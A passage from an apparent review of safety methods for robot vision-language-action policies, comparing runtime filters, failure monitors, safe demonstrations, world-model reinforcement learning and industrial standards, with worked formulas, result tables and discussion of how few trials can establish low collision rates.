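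The barrier condition must also change when the hazard moves. If the vase approaches at speed w, the spare distance shrinks at v + w, so the robot's speed limit is αh − w. With α = 2 and a hazard approaching at 0.05 metres per second, the limit at 0.20 metres is 0.35 metres per second instead of 0.40. At 0.02 metres it is −0.01, so the robot has to back away. Agarwal's filter updates the hazard's position but leaves out its speed, and including it is one of the improvements Agarwal proposes. Agarwal describes the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

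In tests with tasks such as putting a sugar cube in a cup, a small real robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without it. Sixteen attempts per method are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but chance would rarely produce such a large difference in contacts.

The whole system ran on a laptop, and the tests also showed how a filter can compensate for the slow reactions of VLA models. π0.5 took 177 milliseconds to plan each batch of ten actions, or half a second of movement. The filter took about 2 milliseconds to check each action just before the robot carried it out. If someone moves the vase during that half second, the filter can respond before the policy receives a new image.

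Accurate tracking matters more than frequent tracking. Updating the hazard's position at every step instead of every fifth had no measurable benefit, while updating it only every 80 steps was almost as bad as not tracking it. Errors in naming the hazard are harder to notice in average results. In 6 of 624 attempts, the vision-language model gave the same plausible but wrong description, and the filter protected the wrong object.

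### Monitors that raise an alarm

Some failures do not involve a hazard that a filter could enclose in an ellipsoid. A runtime monitor checks the policy's behaviour for signs of failure and raises an alarm, after which the robot stops or a person takes over. It does not correct individual actions. Agia describes one such monitor, Sentinel, which combines two detectors and needs only successful attempts and a task description for setup.

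The first detector looks for erratic behaviour. Many policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If one plan takes the cup to the left of the vase, the next to the right and the one after that to the left again, the robot may end up hitting it. A single change of direction can be harmless when both routes are good, so the detector draws many possible plans each time and compares the two sets. It adds up the differences over the attempt:

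$$\eta = \sum_{i} D\big(\text{old plans}_i,\ \text{new plans}_{i+1}\big)$$

D measures how much the two sets differ over the moments that both cover. The detector raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold, which Agia set at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful attempts. The detector should therefore raise a false alarm in at most about 5% of successful attempts under the same conditions.

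A robot can also fail without moving erratically, for example by putting the cup in the wrong place or standing still. The second detector is a vision-language model that uses the video so far to assess whether the robot is making progress. Agia used GPT-4o for this in most tests.

| Test | Detector | Failures detected | False alarms in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated) | Erratic behaviour | 99% | 6% |
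| | Video | 77% | 9% |
| | Both | 100% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | Erratic behaviour | 80% | 10% |
| | Video | 90% | 0% |
| | Both | 100% | 10% |

In simulated tests where robots mostly failed without moving erratically, the first detector caught only 44% of failures, and the two together caught 93%. The real-robot results come from ten failures and ten successes. One false alarm in ten successes is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate from below 1% to over 40%.

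A false-alarm rate of 13% becomes more of a problem as policies improve. If a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, a monitor that performs as it did in simulation would catch all 10 failures and raise about 12 false alarms. If the policy succeeds in 99, the monitor would raise about 13 false alarms for a single real failure, and operators might start to ignore them.

Timing is a greater limitation for safety. On the real robot, the combined monitor took 9.6 seconds on average to raise an alarm. The video model needed 14 seconds for each answer, which Agia considers acceptable because a robot that is merely stuck does not need immediate attention. Newer models may respond faster. But Agia also states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them. An early alarm can prevent further damage but may come too late to save the first vase. If the policy smoothly carries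 out a plan that knocks over the vase on the way to a successful delivery, its plans are consistent and the task is progressing, so nothing clearly triggers either detector.

### Stopping and keeping a distance in industry

Factories already separate a robot's safety functions from the program that controls its work. A safety controller monitors the robot and can stop it even if the main program has crashed. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, appeared in a new edition in 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the new edition includes the earlier rules for robots that work alongside people and lists three methods:

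- A person guides the robot by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as a person approaches.
- Power and force limiting keeps contact too weak to cause injury.

The distance for the second method has to cover how far both the person and the robot move before the robot stops. The same robot, travelling at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.5 seconds to brake. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a common design value, covers 0.96 metres in those 0.6 seconds. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.25 metres while braking. The total is 1.31 metres, plus an allowance for sensor errors and an outstretched arm. The calculation uses the same reasoning as a predictive filter, except that it assumes the worst case for the person's movement.

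Safety functions also have to meet reliability requirements. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition puts very weak robots in a separate class, whose controls usually have to reach performance level b. That level allows fewer than one dangerous failure of a safety function per 100,000 hours on average. All other industrial robots face stricter requirements. These figures describe failures of the safety equipment, not collisions, so they can't be compared directly with the AEGIS results. But a filter whose perception lets the arm hit an obstacle in almost a third of attempts could not serve as a safety function of this kind.

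The standards do not yet cover every robot that companies want to sell. The part of ISO 10218 on the robot itself, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. The rules for driverless trucks exclude robots that balance on legs, and ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, according to a proposal published by MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology. A standard for these legged robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. It will apply only in workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access, so it will not cover homes. In the United States, a 2026 addition to the R15.08 standards sets out what users of industrial mobile robots must do to operate them safely, according to ANSI,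 the American standards institute. Research on humanoids deals with standards less often than with physical safety, according to Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*.

A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, a problem the American company Agility Robotics has had to solve for its warehouse robot, Digit. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company developed Digit's safety system. An early version had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell whenever it lost contact with the controller, which created a new hazard. Next, the company put the safety controller inside the robot and introduced a controlled stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the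 robot has come to rest without falling. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit worked behind physical barriers.

On 15 September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without those barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. It also gives visual and sound signals before it moves. Agility calls this "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance. The report adds that legged robots are still less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones.

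A plexiglass wall protects people even if the robot hasn't detected them. Without such barriers, safety depends on the AI that Digit 5, due to ship in 2027, uses to detect people. If it misses someone, the safety controller may not stop the robot. Agility argues that companies should measure how often such AI fails, identify the causes and keep monitoring it after deployment, but its account gives no failure rate for its own system. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is also working with FORT Robotics on a handheld device that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately, and on sensing beyond the robot's own sensors.

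## The three approaches tested side by side

The evidence for demonstrations, safety costs and runtime filters comes mostly from studies with different tasks, base models and definitions of a violation, so a 10% violation rate in one study may be worse than 20% in another. Two research teams have since tested several remedies on the same simulated robot and tasks, with the same starting model. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested safe demonstrations and a runtime filter, separately and together. *SafeDojo* compared a filter with reinforcement learning, using a policy already trained on safe demonstrations.

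### How CarryOn's shield works

CarryOn is a system of planning, safety and recovery programs around a VLA model whose parameters stay fixed. Its safety filter, called a shield, lets the robot touch only the target, the surface under it and the destination, and treats every other point that the depth camera measures as an obstacle. With two vases on the table, it would protect both, whereas AEGIS selects one obstacle and ignores everything else. The shield also applies to the object in the gripper, so the cup must stay clear of the vases too.

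The shield works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model takes the target and destination from the instruction. Another network marks them in the camera image, and depth measurements turn the image into points in space.
2. The shield predicts where the gripper and the object it holds will be after each of the next five actions, which together last a quarter of a second.
3. For each predicted position, it calculates the distance to the nearest forbidden point.
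4. The robot carries out only the actions before the first one that brings this distance down to 6.67 centimetres or less. If the very first action does so, the robot moves up and away from the obstacle for three control steps, and the shield checks again with new images.

If the predicted distances are 9.0, 8.1, 7.2, 6.3 and 5.4 centimetres, for example, the robot carries out three actions and then plans again.

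The second step is necessary because a robot arm lags behind its commands. The shield models this lag as

$$\ddot p = \omega^2\,(p_{\text{goal}} - p) - 2\omega\,\dot p$$

where p is the gripper's position, p_goal the commanded position and ω, about 12.25 per second, the speed of the response. An arm that starts at rest covers only about 13% of the commanded distance in one control step of 0.05 seconds. An arm already moving towards the vase keeps moving for a moment, even if the next command points elsewhere. The threshold of 6.67 centimetres therefore includes 5.16 centimetres for movement during the five actions, plus a margin of 1.51.

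CarryOn's shield can only cut a plan short or back away, so the policy has to find a way around the vase by itself, whereas a barrier filter lets the arm slide past. The shield's calculation takes 21 milliseconds, but turning the images into obstacle points takes 171 milliseconds, over three times as long as the VLA model takes to choose its actions.

### Demonstrations and a shield, separately and together

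For their main safety test, Wang and colleagues used the two groups of LIBERO-Safety tasks in which the robot must avoid obstacles on a table or held in a hand. They compared the original π0.5 with the version that Cui and colleagues trained on their 19,664 safe demonstrations. Each combination ran for 900 episodes. The cells show the share of episodes with a violation, then the share in which the robot completed the task without one.

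| | No shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Original π0.5 | 71.1% / 6.7% | 22.7% / 14.6% |
| π0.5 trained on safe demonstrations | 52.6% / 25.3% | 6.1% / 25.6% |

The demonstrations almost quadrupled safe completion, but more than half of the episodes still had violations. The shield alone cut violations by about two-thirds. When Wang and colleagues added it to the trained policy, violations fell by almost nine-tenths, but safe completions rose by only two episodes out of 900.

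Neither remedy made the other redundant. They lowered the violation rate by 18.5 and 48.4 percentage points separately and by 65.0 together, close to the sum of 66.9.

With both remedies, about 68% of episodes ended with neither a violation nor a success, compared with 22% for the trained policy alone, so most of the violations that the shield prevented became harmless failures. The shield's design may be part of the reason, because the robot can stop and retreat until time runs out if the policy keeps outputting the same blocked path.

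The averages also hide large differences between the six groups of episodes. The table gives violation rates.

| Obstacles | Original (%) | Demonstrations (%) | Shield (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the table, familiar | 84.7 | 69.3 | 18.7 | 13.3 |
| On the table, moving | 34.7 | 23.3 | 17.3 | 6.0 |
| On the table, new shapes | 84.0 | 61.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 |
| Hand-held, familiar | 72.0 | 76.0 | 27.3 | 4.7 |
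| Hand-held, moving | 66.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 4.7 |
| Hand-held, new objects and postures | 85.3 | 80.7 | 38.7 | 3.3 |

More than half of the improvement from demonstrations came from moving hand-held obstacles, where training reduced violations from 66.0% to 4.7% and the shield added nothing. The same training made almost no difference when the hand-held obstacles were stationary. The shield's effect was much more even, as expected from a method that measures distances instead of relying on what the policy has learned.

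Wang and colleagues also adapted AEGIS to these tasks. It reduced violations to 49.8% with the original policy and 37.7% with the trained one, smaller reductions than CarryOn's shield achieved. With new hand-held objects, AEGIS led to more safe completions, 29.3% against 16.0% for the trained policy, but it also allowed violations in 54.0% of those episodes, compared with 3.3% for CarryOn. A filter that guards everything probably blocks some routes that a filter guarding one object allows.

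The benefit of demonstrations may be larger than this comparison suggests. When Cui and colleagues tested their own trained π0.5 on the same six groups, it completed 57.1% of attempts safely on average, more than twice the 25.3% that Wang and colleagues measured. With new hand-held objects, Cui and colleagues found collisions in 10.0% of attempts, while Wang and colleagues found violations in 80.7%. Violations include more than collisions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the cause is unclear. If the figures from Cui and colleagues are closer to the truth, good demonstrations alone prevent most collisions, leaving far fewer for a shield to prevent.

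CarryOn also includes a recovery program. When a vision-language model flags a failure, the program takes over from the policy, finds the dropped object, grasps it again and returns control to the policy. Wang and colleagues tested this by moving an object 12 centimetres out of the gripper's hold. The policy alone completed 26 of 200 episodes, and the basic recovery program raised this to 58. A language model then revised the program based on some of the failures, for example by changing the grasp height, and the robot retried the failed episodes. After two such rounds, it had completed 160 of the 200. This 80% success rate counts up to three tries per episode, so it doesn't measure how often a robot would recover on its first try in a new situation.

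### Training inside a world model

While SafeVLA learns in a conventional simulator, SafeDojo uses a world model. It trains Wan 2.2, a video-generation model, to predict what the robot's camera would see after a given sequence of actions. The training data for each group of tasks was 1,500 recorded attempts from the SafeLIBERO simulator, half of them with a collision. A conventional simulator still had to supply the collision labels, but the policy then learns by trial and error entirely in generated video.

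From one starting image, the policy produces 16 different attempts. It proposes eight actions, the world model generates the next eight images, and the policy continues from the last of them. One network rates how likely each image is to show a completed task, and the average rating is the attempt's reward r. Another network predicts the probability of contact for each action, and the average of the 16 highest probabilities is the attempt's safety cost c. Training then compares each attempt i with the whole set:

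$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \eta\,\frac{c_i - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the 16 attempts. Training makes attempts with a high score A more likely. It also adjusts the weight η based on a cost budget of 0.2, like the penalty weight in SafeVLA.

Averaging only the highest contact probabilities keeps a short collision from being averaged out over a long attempt. If 16 of 240 actions have a contact probability of 0.9 and the rest have none, the average over all actions is 0.06, well within the budget, while the average over the highest 16 is 0.9.

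The contact predictor worked well on generated images it had not seen in training. Depending on the group of tasks, it rated a random action with contact as riskier than one without contact 91% to 97% of the time. But a policy that stays within the budget in the world model can still collide outside it. In a tuning test on one task, the chosen policy's predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, yet the robot hit the obstacle in 28% of attempts in the conventional simulator.

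### Reinforcement learning compared with a filter

All the methods in the *SafeDojo* comparison start from the same version of OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations from SafeLIBERO. The comparison therefore measures what a filter or reinforcement learning adds after this fine-tuning, but not how much the demonstrations contributed.

Level I of SafeLIBERO places obstacles near the target, and Level II places them across the arm's path. Training used only Level I, so Level II tests unfamiliar layouts. At each level, every method made 50 attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 800 in total. The collision-free rates are averages of the per-task results in the paper's appendix.

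| Method | Level I success (%) | Level I safe success (%) | Level I collision-free (%) | Level II success (%) | Level II safe success (%) | Level II collision-free (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | 52.1 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 52.1 | 43.4 | 70.6 |
| With AEGIS | 32.4 | 28.5 | 81.5 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 88.5 |
| With SafeVLA | 54.3 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 75.9 |
| With WMPO | 60.6 | 44.9 | 64.4 | 55.8 | 46.1 | 68.3 |
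| With SafeDojo | 64.5 | 53.3 | 72.8 | 57.0 | 49.6 | 73.8 |

AEGIS prevented the most collisions on both levels, and SafeDojo achieved the most safe successes. Which reduced harm most depends on whether an unfinished task counts as harm. For a robot carrying plates, a failed attempt wastes only a little time, so AEGIS has the better record. But a robot delivering medicine can also harm a patient by failing to deliver it.

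A comparison with WMPO helps explain SafeDojo's advantage. WMPO also trains in a world model, but only for task success, with no safety cost. On Level I, it matched SafeVLA's safe success because it completed more tasks, but its collision-free rate was almost the same as that of a policy trained on demonstrations alone. SafeDojo improved both task completion and the collision-free rate. Its higher completion may therefore come largely from practising in a world model, and its lower collision rate from the safety cost. In an experiment on a single task, removing the contact predictor reduced safe success from 48% to 38%, which supports this explanation.

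On Level I, SafeDojo led SafeVLA by 8.25 percentage points in safe success. On Level II, it led by only one attempt out of 800, and SafeVLA avoided slightly more collisions. SafeVLA improved on the demonstrations by about 6 points on both levels. SafeDojo's improvement fell from 14 points on Level I to 6 on Level II, so its additional benefit did not carry over to new obstacle layouts.

Two choices may also have favoured SafeDojo on Level I. Its developers trained a separate policy for each task, whereas SafeVLA seems to have used one policy for each group of four tasks. They also tested several starting values for η on a Level I task that counts towards the main results. Safe success on that task was 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6, and they chose 0.2.

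The same methods also ran on real Franka arms, in five tasks with a box in the way and ten attempts per task. SafeDojo completed 35 of the 50 attempts safely, SafeVLA 18, AEGIS 8 and the policy trained on demonstrations alone 5.

### Why AEGIS helped in some tests and not in others

AEGIS raised task success by almost 10 points in its developers' own tests but lowered it by almost 20 points on Level I of the *SafeDojo* comparison. The next table compares safe success in tests by three other teams. Wang and colleagues ran the LIBERO-Safety tests, and the last two rows come from *SafeDojo*.

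| Test | Base policy | Safe success without AEGIS (%) | Safe success with AEGIS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLIBERO, Agarwal's test | π0.5 | 15.1 | 49.8 |
| LIBERO-Safety | VLAct | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| LIBERO-Safety | OpenVLA-OFT | 6.9 | 12.3 |
| LIBERO-Safety | π0.5 | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| LIBERO-Safety | π0.5 trained on safe demonstrations | 25.3 | 25.4 |
| SafeLIBERO, Level I | OpenVLA-OFT trained on safe demonstrations | 39.0 | 28.5 |
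| SafeLIBERO, Level II | OpenVLA-OFT trained on safe demonstrations | 43.4 | 30.5 |

Much of the difference in AEGIS's results comes from the base policy. AEGIS helped every policy that had not learned to avoid obstacles, but neither of the two that had. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, π0.5 alone collided so often that preventing collisions also helped it complete its tasks. The OpenVLA-OFT policy in *SafeDojo* already avoided collisions in 64% of Level I attempts, so AEGIS had fewer failures to prevent and could still disrupt attempts that would have gone well. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data.

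That does not explain why safe success fell by more than 10 points in one study and stayed level in the other. Calibration errors are a possible cause, because AEGIS needs accurate camera positions. If an obstacle's ellipsoid is a few centimetres off, the filter may guard empty space or keep the gripper away from its target. The per-task results contain signs of such errors. When the robot had to put orange juice in a basket, adding AEGIS reduced the share of collision-free attempts from 64% to 40%. A filter guarding the right obstacle in the right place should rarely increase collisions. In one of the long tasks, the robot had no collisions when AEGIS was running, but it also never completed the task.

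Differences in implementation could have the same effect. *SafeDojo* had to adapt AEGIS to a different base policy, as Wang and colleagues did for their tests. *VLPSA* (2026), which presents a filter for the robot's whole body, also tests a version of AEGIS. In its tests, both filters raised task success and achieved similar safe success, but VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS. Among these studies, only *SafeDojo* found a large drop, so its result is weak evidence against filters in general.

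A team with a competing method ran each of these comparisons. The results may still be right, but developers know their own method best and have more reason to tune it. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that 82.8% of attempts were collision-free with its filter and 77.9% with AEGIS. The AEGIS figures match those of Hu and colleagues in every group of tasks, so they were probably copied rather than measured again. The two methods also received different information. The filter was given exact obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find the obstacles in camera images, which may explain some of the filter's lead.

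Neither main study tested all three approaches together. The obvious next experiment would be to train a policy with a safety cost and then run it behind a shield like CarryOn's.

### What a small number of trials can prove

Wang and colleagues also tested their shield on a real robot that had learned to move a carrot with no obstacles present. With an obstacle in the way, the robot completed all 20 attempts without contact when it used the shield, and none of 20 when it didn't. If the shield made no difference, the chance of all 20 contact-free attempts falling in the shielded group would be about 1 in 138 billion, so 20 attempts per condition are enough to show that the shield works in this setting.

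They are far too few to show that contact is rare. If the true probability of a violation is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For n = 20 this gives 13.9%. A robot that touches the obstacle in one attempt out of eight would still complete about 7% of 20-attempt tests without touching it.

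| Clean attempts in a row | Highest violation rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A household robot that carries out 30 tasks a day completes about 11,000 a year, so even a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean roughly one violation per robot per year. Showing that the rate is no higher than that takes about 30,000 attempts without a violation. At one minute each, that is 500 hours, or three weeks of continuous testing. If one violation occurs, about 47,000 attempts are needed in total.

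When some attempts do fail, the Wilson interval gives the range of plausible rates. Fan and colleagues use it in *SafeVLA-Bench*. For an observed rate p̂ in n attempts, its limits at 95% confidence are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

SafeDojo had 35 safe successes in 50 real attempts, which is compatible with a true rate between 56% and 81%. SafeVLA had 18, which is compatible with a rate between 24% and 50%. The ranges don't overlap, so SafeDojo was very probably better on these tasks. AEGIS had 8 and the demonstrations alone had 5, a difference that could easily be chance. For a single task with ten attempts, nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 60% to 98%.

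Larger tests have limits that these formulas don't capture. The 900 episodes in the CarryOn table cover only 30 tasks, and repeated attempts at one task tend to have similar outcomes, so the results leave more uncertainty about a new task than 900 independent episodes would. Many of the safe completion rates in individual groups are close to 20%, the score a policy would get if it mastered one task in five and failed the other four.

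Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. When Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on safety preferences three times, the average safety rate was 90.8%, but the best of the three policies reached 94.5%. Testing that policy thousands more times would measure its safety rate more precisely, but would not show how safe a policy from another training run would be.

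## Whether correcting a robot's actions makes it fail its task

When CarryOn's shield guarded a policy trained on safe demonstrations, about two-thirds of the episodes ended with no violation but an unfinished task. Critics of runtime filters expect this result because, they argue, a filter pushes the arm off its learned path into positions the policy wasn't trained for, which leaves the robot safe but useless. Defenders can cite AEGIS, which raised average task success in its developers' own tests. Both sides can be right, because a filter may help some attempts succeed and cause others to fail.

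### How a correction leads to failure

Suppose every demonstrator carried the cup straight across a clear table, and a vase now stands in the way.

1. The policy requests a straight movement, and the filter adds some upward or sideways velocity to keep the gripper clear of the vase.
2. The arm leaves the demonstrated path. The next camera image shows the cup higher or farther to the side than in any recording.
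3. No demonstration covers this image, so the policy's next action is unreliable. It may point back towards the familiar path, and therefore at the vase, or in some unhelpful direction.
4. The filter corrects this action too, which can take the arm even farther from the training data.

This resembles the drift that imitation errors cause, except that the filter starts it. Hu and colleagues saw this when AEGIS lifted the arm unusually high, where the policy could behave erratically and fail to return to its goal. They recommend collecting training data for such positions.

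The arm can also get stuck without leaving its path. If the policy outputs a movement straight at the vase, the closest safe action is a slower version of the same movement. The arm slows as it nears the boundary and stays there, because nothing in the calculation favours going left or right.

Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to solve this by planning a detour. When the policy's next few actions lead into an obstacle, a program draws one route around each side and picks the better one. Each route has a point where the detour starts, a point beyond the obstacle and a point where the arm rejoins the policy's path. The filter then solves

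$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u\ \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|u - u_{\text{route}}\|^2$$

subject to the usual barrier condition, where u_route points to the next point on the route and λ sets how much the route counts. With λ = 1, a policy request of 0.40 metres per second forwards and a route request of 0.30 sideways combine to 0.20 forwards and 0.15 sideways, before any safety correction. On SafeLIBERO, safe success was 49.7%, compared with 47.2% for AEGIS. That is a difference of 8 attempts out of 320, which could easily be chance.

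### Attempts rescued and attempts ruined

An average success rate can hide both effects. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, π0.5 made 1,600 attempts without a filter and 1,600 with one that guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm.

| Outcome | No filter (%) | With filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds safely | 15.1 | 52.9 |
| Succeeds with a collision | 44.9 | 8.8 |
| Fails safely | 1.5 | 21.9 |
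| Fails with a collision | 38.5 | 16.4 |

Safe failures became almost fifteen times as common, as the critics would predict, but the combined rate of safe and unsafe failures fell slightly, from 40.0% to 38.4%. Many of the safe failures may therefore be attempts that would otherwise have failed with a collision. These totals do not show how many attempts the filter caused to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

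*Back on Track* (2026) counted the attempts ruined by a related method, in which a world model plans new actions when a monitor predicts that the robot will fail. The interventions turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures. On a task the policy already completed 98% of the time, the system intervened in 5 of 300 attempts and gained one success. On the hardest task, it intervened in 211 attempts and gained 62 successes. The method was meant to finish tasks rather than prevent harm, but its larger gain on the harder task fits the AEGIS results, where the filter helped weak policies more than policies that had already learned to avoid obstacles.

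### The InteR-VLA experiment

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different demonstrations would help a policy cope with a filter's corrections. A real Franka arm had to put a sponge into a basket and close a drawer, with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every run. The filter followed the design of AEGIS.

The researchers fine-tuned two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. For each task, all versions shared 50 ordinary demonstrations and received 150 more of one kind:

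- **Ordinary:** the person took the direct path, with obstacles nearby but never in the way.
- **Varied paths:** the person finished the task along curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle in the way.
- **Ways round:** an obstacle blocked the direct path, and the person went over it or past it on the left or right.

The table gives safe success rates, each from 20 runs.

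| Task and model | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Varied paths, filter | Ways round, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The robot had a collision in all 80 runs without the filter, although it often finished the task anyway. It had none in the 240 runs with the filter. AEGIS allowed far more collisions in simulation, so simpler scenes and a less sensitive test for collisions probably explain part of this result.

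The results for ordinary demonstrations support the critics. Adding the filter cut π0.5's success rate from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task. GR00T N1.5 fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task but rose slightly on the sponge task, from 35% to 40%. The drop in success therefore depends on the model as well as the filter.

The other two columns show that better demonstrations can repair most of this damage. Over all four combinations, safe success with the filter was 18 out of 80 after ordinary demonstrations, 57 after varied paths and 66 after ways round an obstacle. Both improvements over ordinary demonstrations are far too large to be chance, but the difference between 57 and 66 could be. This matters because varied paths can be collected without obstacles, so nobody has to predict which hazards the robot will meet.

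Both new kinds of data also helped when Huang and colleagues changed the obstacle's size, type or location. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations were at least 20 percentage points behind in every one of these settings. In a harder test, two obstacles blocked the way to the basket, and an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped object stood in front of the drawer. With π0.5, both new kinds of data gave at least 55% safe success, compared with 0% and 5% for ordinary demonstrations.

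### Which part of the data helped

The amount of data does not explain the improvement. When Huang and colleagues cut the additional demonstrations for the sponge task from 150 to 50, π0.5 still reached 50% and 60% safe success with the two new kinds of data. It had reached only 5% with 150 additional ordinary demonstrations.

Another test varied the number of routes around the obstacle while keeping the number of demonstrations the same. Safe success was higher with two routes (left and right) than with one (over the top), and highest with all three. Because the two-route version left out the route over the top, some of the difference may come from which routes the policy learned rather than how many.

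The skill also carried over between tasks. The researchers trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of different ways around an obstacle in the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task. With the filter on, this policy completed the drawer task safely in 65% of trials, compared with 5% after training on ordinary demonstrations alone. Developers may therefore not need varied demonstrations for every task, although two tasks on the same arm are limited evidence.

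Finally, the researchers switched the filter off for the sponge task. The table shows how often π0.5 then avoided a collision.

| Training data | Familiar obstacles | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Varied paths | 80% | 50% |
| Ways round an obstacle | 65% | 35% |

With the filter on, all four figures were 100%. The demonstrations taught the policy to finish the task from more positions, but did not make it reliably safe. Surprisingly, the policy with practice in avoidance collided more often than the one without. The gap is only three runs out of 20 in each column, so it may be chance. Many of the curved and shifted paths may also have missed the obstacle.

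### What the coverage proposition proves

Huang and colleagues support their method with a short proof about which states the training data cover. Let p_S describe how often the robot visits each state when it runs with the filter, p_0 how often ordinary demonstrations visit it, and p_ν how often the additional ones do. They measure the distance between two such distributions as

$$TV(q,r) = \int |q(s) - r(s)|\,ds$$

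If the additional demonstrations make up a share β of the dataset, the combined data have the distribution (1 − β)p_0 + βp_ν. By the triangle inequality,

$$TV\big((1-\beta)p_0 + \beta p_\nu,\ p_S\big) \le (1-\beta)\,TV(p_0,p_S) + \beta\,TV(p_\nu,p_S)$$

So if the additional demonstrations are closer to p_S than the ordinary ones, the combined dataset is closer too.

For example, suppose the filtered robot spends half its time on the direct path and half beside it. Ordinary demonstrations that never leave the path are at a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from the filtered robot. If the additional demonstrations spend 40% of their time on the path, 40% beside it and 20% elsewhere, their distance is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. The additional demonstrations made up three-quarters of the data in the experiment, so the combined dataset would have 55% of its time on the path, 30% beside it and 15% elsewhere,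 which is also a distance of 0.4.

The proposition's most important assumption is that the additional demonstrations are closer to what the filtered robot will meet. Engineers cannot check this while collecting the data, because the robot has not yet run with the filter, and Huang and colleagues do not report the distances afterwards. The proof also treats p_S as fixed, but a policy trained on new data will move the robot differently and trigger different corrections, so p_S will change. DAgger deals with this by collecting data in repeated rounds.

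Closer coverage also doesn't guarantee more success, because a dataset can be closer on average and still lack the few states from which the robot has to squeeze past the vase. The evidence that varied demonstrations work comes from the robot runs, not from the proposition.

### Braking without leaving the path

A filter can avoid the whole problem by changing only the robot's speed. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, presented a path-consistent safety filter called PACS, which works as follows:

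1. The policy outputs a sequence of actions, and PACS calculates a smooth trajectory through the resulting positions.
2. Like other predictive filters, PACS checks that the robot could still brake in time, in this case along the same path. It calculates all the space the robot could occupy before it stops and all the space a nearby person could reach by then, given limits on the person's speed and on measurement errors.
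3. If the two spaces do not overlap, the robot continues. Otherwise it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The filter delays the arm but does not change the positions it passes through. Römer and colleagues gave the policy camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so a stopped arm produces much the same input as an arm moving through that point in a demonstration. This approach would work less well for throwing a ball, where speed is part of the task.

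Some tasks require contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand. For these, PACS lets the robot touch a person if the robot's kinetic energy is low enough. The limits are 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 for a hand that the robot could trap, and 0.001 for contact near the eye. If the moving part has an effective mass of 4 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 36, 8 and 2 centimetres per second, using E = ½mv².

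Römer and colleagues compared PACS with a barrier-function filter in three simulated tasks with a moving ball on the table. They then tested both on a real arm that sorted red blocks into a box while a person removed the green ones. The table gives task success rates, from 100 runs per simulated task and 30 per method on the real arm. PACS allowed no contact while the robot was moving.

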